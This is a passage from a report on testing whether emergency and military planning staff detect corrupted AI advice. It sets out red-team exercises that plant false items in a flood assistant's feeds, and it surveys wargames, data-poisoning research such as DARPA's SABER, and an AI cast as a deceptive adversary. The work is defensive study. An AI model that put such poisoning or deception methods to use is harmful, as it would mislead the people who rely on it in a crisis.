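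Here p₁ and p₂ are the true detection rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so that if the course had no effect, the study would wrongly report a difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of finding the difference if it is real. With rates of 40 and 70 percent, the calculation is

> n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09 = 39.2

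The agency therefore needs about 40 independent teams in each group, or 80 in all. A slightly stricter formula gives 42 per group. Detecting smaller effects requires far more teams. Each group would need about 170 teams to distinguish 40 percent from 55 percent.

Running one cell for eight nights doesn't produce eight independent teams, because the same people bring the same habits to every run. The formula for the effective number of sources applies here too. If each team faces five false items and the correlation between its results is 0.3, the five items count as about 2.3 independent tests. The agency would then need only about 18 teams per group, provided that the items are equally hard and detecting one doesn't make the team more alert to the others.

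Few counties could find even 18 teams, but a national agency could combine results from many counties if they all used the same injects and scoring rules. A single county can still learn a lot from one exercise, because it can find some faults without statistics. For example, one failed call is enough to show that the flood plan has the wrong number for the caretaker.

### Keeping false data out of live systems

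An exercise that plants false shelter closures could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *AI Integrity* recommends attacking dedicated test systems, with isolated computers and replicas of the training process, rather than systems in service. The flood cell therefore needs a separate copy of the assistant with its own library, recorded feeds and a stored set of web pages in place of live search. The copy should be unable to send messages outside the exercise. Players' calls and emails should go to the control cell, even when a player dials a real number from the flood plan.

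The most likely leaks happen automatically. The assistant may save a false closure in its memory, or the supplier may use the exercise logs to train next year's model. The organisers should give the copy its own memory and get the supplier's written agreement to exclude the logs from training. Someone also has to check shared folders and screenshots, since a picture of the asbestos notice could reach parents within minutes. An invented school name would limit the damage.

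FEMA says organisers should clearly mark documents and messages as exercise material. If the mark appears on every item, true or false, it won't reveal which ones are false. But the assistant could behave differently if the model reads the word "exercise" in each message. Organisers can show the mark on players' screens but store it in a field that the model doesn't receive. They should also leave out any claim that an inject is real. The drill message that led to Hawaii's false missile alert included such a claim.

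Each false item also needs an entry in a register that lists its identification number, its digital fingerprint and the places where controllers put it. After the exercise, a technician searches the live systems for those fingerprints. The technician also searches for key phrases from the items, because a summary of a false notice would have a different fingerprint. The safest way to clean up the test copy is to delete all of it, along with any poisoned model, because removing the items one at a time could miss a summary that the assistant wrote from them.

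Players need to know beforehand that the organisers may give them false information and record what they do. They can agree to this some weeks earlier without learning which nights contain an attack. Organisers should give the same briefing before each run, telling players that information may be wrong, late or incomplete, as on any real night. A fresh warning about attackers would encourage players to distrust everything, and the exercise includes genuine emergencies to test for that.

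FEMA wants players in discussion-based exercises to know they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, and the same promise makes sense here. If the county used the results in staff appraisals, a cautious duty officer might flag everything to avoid blame. The police, the school and the levee inspector need to know the dates and the agreed stop phrase, in case a player contacts one of them by another route.

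## Do exercise results predict performance in a real crisis?

Suppose the flood cell flags six of the seven false items over its eight nights and wrongly rejects only one of the sixteen true ones. The county would want to know whether the cell would do as well in a real flood, with neighbours in danger and no controllers in the next room. Very little direct evidence bears on that question. None of the nine exercises and programmes described below is known to have given a planning team secretly corrupted AI advice, so any answer has to draw on other kinds of exercise and on research into wargames and staff training.

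### Reasons to trust an exercise and reasons for doubt

Exercises can reveal problems that tests of the software miss. An engineer can measure how often the flood assistant retrieves a forged notice, but not whether the duty officer knows who is allowed to switch off a feed. RAND Europe's tabletop exercises exposed a problem that testing the AI model would not have revealed. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials had no trustworthy way to assess a dangerous model for themselves, so they depended on whatever its developer chose to tell them.

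Exercises also let people experience events that seldom happen. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) recommends wargames to political scientists partly for this reason. A planning staff may go for years without a known attack on its AI, so an exercise may be its only chance to practise doubting a familiar tool and then recovering. Hershkovitz calls for wargames with unreliable AI output for similar reasons. *Wargames as Data* (2023) adds that players, unlike survey respondents, have to deal with the consequences of their choices, and that competition makes them take the game more seriously.

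On the other hand, people in an exercise know that something is going to go wrong, so they may check a notice about the school that they would have accepted on an ordinary day. Low stakes could have the opposite effect, because a player who loses only points may skip a tedious phone call. Since the first effect raises the cell's score and the second lowers it, the county can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

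The realism of the game may matter too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites an argument that players feel the weight of their decisions more in a realistic simulation than in an abstract one. A cell that sees the residents as a number on a screen might accept a risk it would refuse if the coaches were waiting outside.

The people who run an exercise can also influence its result. An article in Lawfare warns that control cells, which decide what follows from the players' moves, could steer a game towards a result its sponsor wants. For example, if the supplier of the flood assistant helped write the injects, it might choose false items that its product handles well.

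Finally, analysts need enough players and repetitions to draw conclusions that go beyond one game, according to PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame can't prove a theory at all, because too many things vary at once and nobody can be sure that the game resembles reality.

These objections give more reason to doubt good results than bad ones. If the cell can't find the levee inspector's number in an exercise, with nobody in danger, it probably won't find it during a flood. Finding the number in the exercise is weaker evidence that the cell would find it in a real flood, because the person who knew where to look might be on holiday. The exercise itself causes some failures, such as when a player doesn't realise that the rules allow a phone call, but organisers can usually identify those by asking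 the player afterwards.

### The public record

The nine events differ most in what the AI did during play:

| Event | Players | Role of AI | Corrupted advice to a planning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA tabletops, 2024 | Government, AI companies and foreign partners, later also infrastructure operators | Subject of the scenario | None reported |
| RAND Europe tabletops, published July 2026 | German, Dutch and French officials, 15 to 20 per session | Subject of the scenario | None reported |
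| US Army AI tabletop, April 2026 | 14 technology executives, with Army leaders | The fictional enemy's weapon, and a possible defence | None reported |
| US Air Force DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators, with seven software teams | Planning adviser | None reported |
| NATO Joint Warfare Centre, November 2025 | Number not published | Umpire, assistant and player | None reported |
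| US Army staff college, November 2025 | 32 officers | Umpire | None reported, but officers corrected ordinary errors |
| National Security Institute, November 2025 | 15 NATO attachés and senior military representatives | Opponent | None, though the opponent made false claims |
| Capture the Narrative, 2025 | 108 student teams | The attackers' bots and the voters | None, because the students were the attackers |
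| DARPA's SABER programme, in progress | Specialist attackers and defenders | Control of vehicles and drones | None planned, because the targets are machines |

The first three were discussions about AI. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, wanted to learn how companies and governments should share information when somebody attacks an AI system. Its second exercise tested a draft playbook for such incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, and the agency published the final version in January 2025. This work produced a set of procedures but did not measure how well anyone had performed.

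In RAND Europe's scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the officials lost the influence they had over the first developer. Shamir and colleagues recorded what the officials discussed and what they thought a government should prepare. One conclusion was that specific instructions for the people most at risk were more useful than broad warnings. The exercises provide useful evidence about government procedures, but their summary mentions no AI system advising the players.

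At its half-day event, the US Army asked executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI which existing AI tools could help defend its networks. In the scenario, an enemy's AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The published account doesn't describe any test of whether defenders would notice if one of their own tools had been compromised.

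### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has come closest to testing a working planning team. In its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, developers and military operators try out software that recommends courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account from an Air Force public affairs office, gives initial results from the third experiment. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tools' options met that standard.

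The comparison may exaggerate the software's advantage in ordinary work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover a scenario like this one, which combined several services and types of warfare. The human planners' 48 percent may therefore be lower than they would score on familiar problems.

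A high viability score is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. A plan can be workable and still rest on a forged report, and judges who had read the same report would mark the plan as valid. The organisers watched for hallucinations, in which an AI system invents information, and saw none. Henley mentions no deliberately false inputs. Controllers introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. They could announce a false closure in the same way, so a future experiment could include false inputs with little new equipment.

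Operators trusted the tools more as the experiment went on. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. It is sensible to trust software more when it works, but a long record of accurate advice makes staff less watchful for an attack, and an exercise in which nobody tampers with the advice could do the same.

The second DASH experiment showed that a single fault can affect many recommendations. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University, the Air Force's education arm. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so the fault accounted for at least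 two-thirds of the invalid ones. The fault was accidental, but an attacker who planted a similar one could affect thousands of options at once.

*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a later, related trial. In the latest DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew for two weeks while researchers collected data on workload, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Lower workload could lead to more checking, but only if staff use the spare time for it. Researchers could test this by planting one false input and seeing whether anyone used that time to question it.

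### AI as umpire and opponent

In a trial called Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested language models in several wargaming roles, including umpiring, helping players and running one side. When the AI played a whole game by itself, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When people joined in, it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. Rewriting the rules in a structured format significantly improved its compliance, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

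If reformatting the rules improves an AI system's performance this much, a new model or document format could change it just as much, and the results of an old exercise may no longer apply. The county would have to repeat at least part of its exercise whenever the supplier made a major update.

The US Army's staff college provides the best example of officers correcting an AI system during planning. In *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, Williams, Joyce and colleagues describe two groups of 16 officers who planned a campaign in the Pacific, then used an AI system to work out the results of each move. After every turn, the officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking its answer. They raised the enemy's lethality when the AI underestimated missile attacks, and corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic. The AI also found a fuel shortage that the officers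 responsible for supplies had missed.

These officers had two advantages that a team under attack might lack. They could check the AI's answers against tables of missile effects, and the faculty already knew from earlier versions that the system could favour the American side. An attacker could get around both by introducing an unfamiliar error that no table covers.

Williams and colleagues also compared the groups with others that planned without AI. They report that the AI groups identified 40 percent more risks and alternative courses, and that the pace of play rose fivefold. The fivefold figure may be too high, because the two AI groups appear to have completed nine full turns between them, or four to five each, while the other groups completed one or two. The article doesn't say that the college assigned officers to groups at random, and instructors and students who took part in the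 programme wrote it, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a third wargame, in which a version of ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO attachés and senior military representatives. It invented a legal justification for Russia's presence near Svalbard and answered a NATO move with staged film footage and a complaint to the United Nations. The footage and the complaint divided the players between those who wanted to press on and those who urged restraint. False information therefore affected the discussion even though everyone knew it came from an opponent. Players would probably be less suspicious of a false claim from their own team's assistant.

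Wolfe's experts found that the AI played Russia too rationally and sometimes applied predetermined pressure regardless of what NATO did. This is a risk for organisers who want to save money by using an AI attacker, because a cell could learn to beat the AI's habits and still lose to a human attacker who notices which phone line the cell always uses.

### Attackers on a simulated platform

Capture the Narrative, a competition led by the University of New South Wales (UNSW), put students on the attacking side. Teams from 18 Australian universities had four weeks to influence a fictional presidential election on a private social media platform. Each team could run 40 bots. The voters were 4,000 AI characters, each with an age, a job and opinions that could change as they read posts. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) reports that the bots wrote about 7.1 million posts,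 roughly 60 percent of everything on the platform.

UNSW's *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (2025) reports that the students moved the result among AI voters by almost two percentage points. Human voters might have reacted differently. In one respect, AI voters are more like the flood assistant, since both are software reading a feed full of coordinated posts. But the designers wrote the rule for when a voter's opinion changed, so the size of the swing partly reflects their settings.

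The organisers hoped that building bots would teach students to recognise them. In surveys before and after the competition, students' confidence in spotting bots didn't change significantly. Only 83 students completed the second survey, compared with 256 for the first. The surveys also didn't measure skill, so some students may have become better at spotting bots without feeling more confident, or gained confidence without getting better.

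Some teams in the competition gave up on subtle persuasion and flooded the platform with posts because the scoring rewarded likes and reposts. An attacker trying to change a single evacuation order would not need likes, so this kind of scoring trains teams to defend against the wrong opponent. Students also reported less guilt and anxiety about spreading misinformation after the competition than before. Vassar and colleagues suggest that low stakes made students more willing to use such tactics, which supports the concern that people behave differently when nobody can get hurt. The researchers plan to add a defensive phase in which teams identify and stop rival bots.

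### Realistic attacks, but on vehicles

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for advanced technology, runs the programme most focused on corrupted inputs, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build a model "red team", a group of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. DARPA says that researchers have so far tested data poisoning and similar attacks under much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the risks to military AI in service "remain largely unknown".

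SABER covers more than the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, lists sensors, data pipelines and communication links among the places an enemy could attack. DARPA also wants to learn how an enemy could combine several methods, much as the attacker does on the flood cell's last night.

The plan lasts about two years. After four months of preparation, teams spend nine months attacking and defending self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeat the process with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop methods and tools for the programme. If SABER publishes its results, they could show which attacks work outside a laboratory.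 They would not show whether a planning staff would notice the effects, because a slightly wrong ranking of roads is much harder to spot than a vehicle driving into a ditch.

### What unpublished work could change

The closest public evidence comes from laboratory experiments with simplified tasks. The trivia teams in *Learning to Lie* had an assistant that turned hostile without warning, and in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), people worked with a deceptive AI on a drone task in virtual reality. According to the second paper, teams often combine their members' answers based on how confident each person feels, which fails if the AI has made everyone confident of the same mistake. Neither experiment tested the procedures of a real planning staff.

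Large exercises have included false information for years. Locked Shields, a NATO-linked cyber exercise, has used injects ranging from deepfakes to media pressure, according to Sokk's thesis. Those injects targeted the participants and the public around them. The thesis doesn't describe any that reached players through an AI adviser.

Classified or unpublished exercises may well have gone further. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how often their staff miss a poisoned recommendation, since an enemy could use the figure to decide whether to try poisoning one. A single well-run classified exercise could show that trained staff catch most corrupted advice, or hardly any, and either result would change how much a ministry should spend on human review. Outsiders could use such results only if the ministry released basic figures such as the number of teams, the detection rate and the false-alarm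 rate, which it could do without describing the attacks.

### How well practice carries over

Research on wargames gives little support for treating an exercise score as a forecast. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes wargames as useful for insight into how people decide, but not as predictions or complete copies of reality. PolicyEd takes a similar position. The county would therefore learn more from finding out why the cell believed the asbestos story than from its exact score that night.

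Phishing tests offer a more direct comparison, because employees receive the fake emails during ordinary work and don't know which ones are tests. At UC San Diego Health, researchers sent about 19,500 employees ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who received training after clicking a bad link failed later tests only about two percentage points less often than those who received none. The message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked the link in one about holiday policy.

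The gap between those two emails is a strong reason not to test staff with a single false item. A cell that rejects a clumsy false levee warning might accept a more convincing one, so a detection rate depends on both the staff and the injects. The study also shows that a realistic surprise test can measure behaviour well even when the accompanying training does little good.

Hospital simulations give more reason for optimism. Maternity staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol used a mannequin to practise delivering babies whose shoulders get stuck. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the injury rate among babies in real births of this kind fell from 9.3 percent before the training to 2.3 percent afterwards. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in care may have contributed.

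The two cases probably differ because the tasks differ. A midwife facing a stuck shoulder knows there is an emergency and can follow steps she has rehearsed. An employee reading a phishing email first has to realise that something is wrong. Returning to the paper map or calling the inspector resembles the midwife's task, so practice is likely to help. Noticing that a fluent recommendation rests on one forged web page is more like spotting the phishing email. If this comparison holds, exercises will help the cell recover from a problem more than they help it notice one, and the county should rely on provenance displays and fixed checking rules to prompt staff to question a recommendation in the first place.

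### Making the results more trustworthy

Unannounced injects are the most direct way to deal with players who expect tricks. The county could get the staff's consent in advance, then place one false item in the copy of the assistant during an ordinary training shift without telling them the date. One such item a month would disrupt work less than four full days of exercises and would come closer to measuring normal alertness.

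A few successes would still prove little. If the cell caught ten surprise items out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 percent, because a cell that misses 26 percent of such items has about a 5 percent chance of catching ten in a row. After 60 catches in a row, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5 percent. Repeated runs narrow the range if the organisers vary the items. They also show whether a skill lasts. A cell that calls the caretaker in March but not in September needs a refresher or a simpler rule.

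Without a comparison group, the county also can't tell whether its cell improved because of a new provenance display or because the second exercise was easier. The Lawfare article recommends controlled experiments for this reason. Laboratories can run them more cheaply than counties can. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), for instance, uses a naval game in which players have 30 seconds to weigh advice from two AI systems, one for attack and one for defence. Even a controlled experiment can't show that an improvement will carry over to a real flood.

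Organisers need to check exercise results against real events. *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests running a game based on a historical battle and comparing its outcome with what happened. The same method would work with the false report about the Chinese ship. Organisers could change the names and the cargo, give the report to several staffs, and see how many question it before the aircraft take off. If almost every staff did so within minutes, the exercise would probably be too easy or the players too suspicious, since the real staff did not. A result that matched the real event would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a game can produce the right outcome for the wrong reasons.

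The flood cell can do an easier check using its own logs. On ordinary nights, the assistant passes on surprising items, such as a closed road or a shelter without power. The county can compare how often staff verify these items before acting on ordinary nights and during an exercise. Suppose they verify 80 percent in the exercise but 30 percent on ordinary nights. Their exercise score would then be good evidence of what they can do when alert, but much weaker evidence of how they will respond to a real attack, which could come on an ordinary night.
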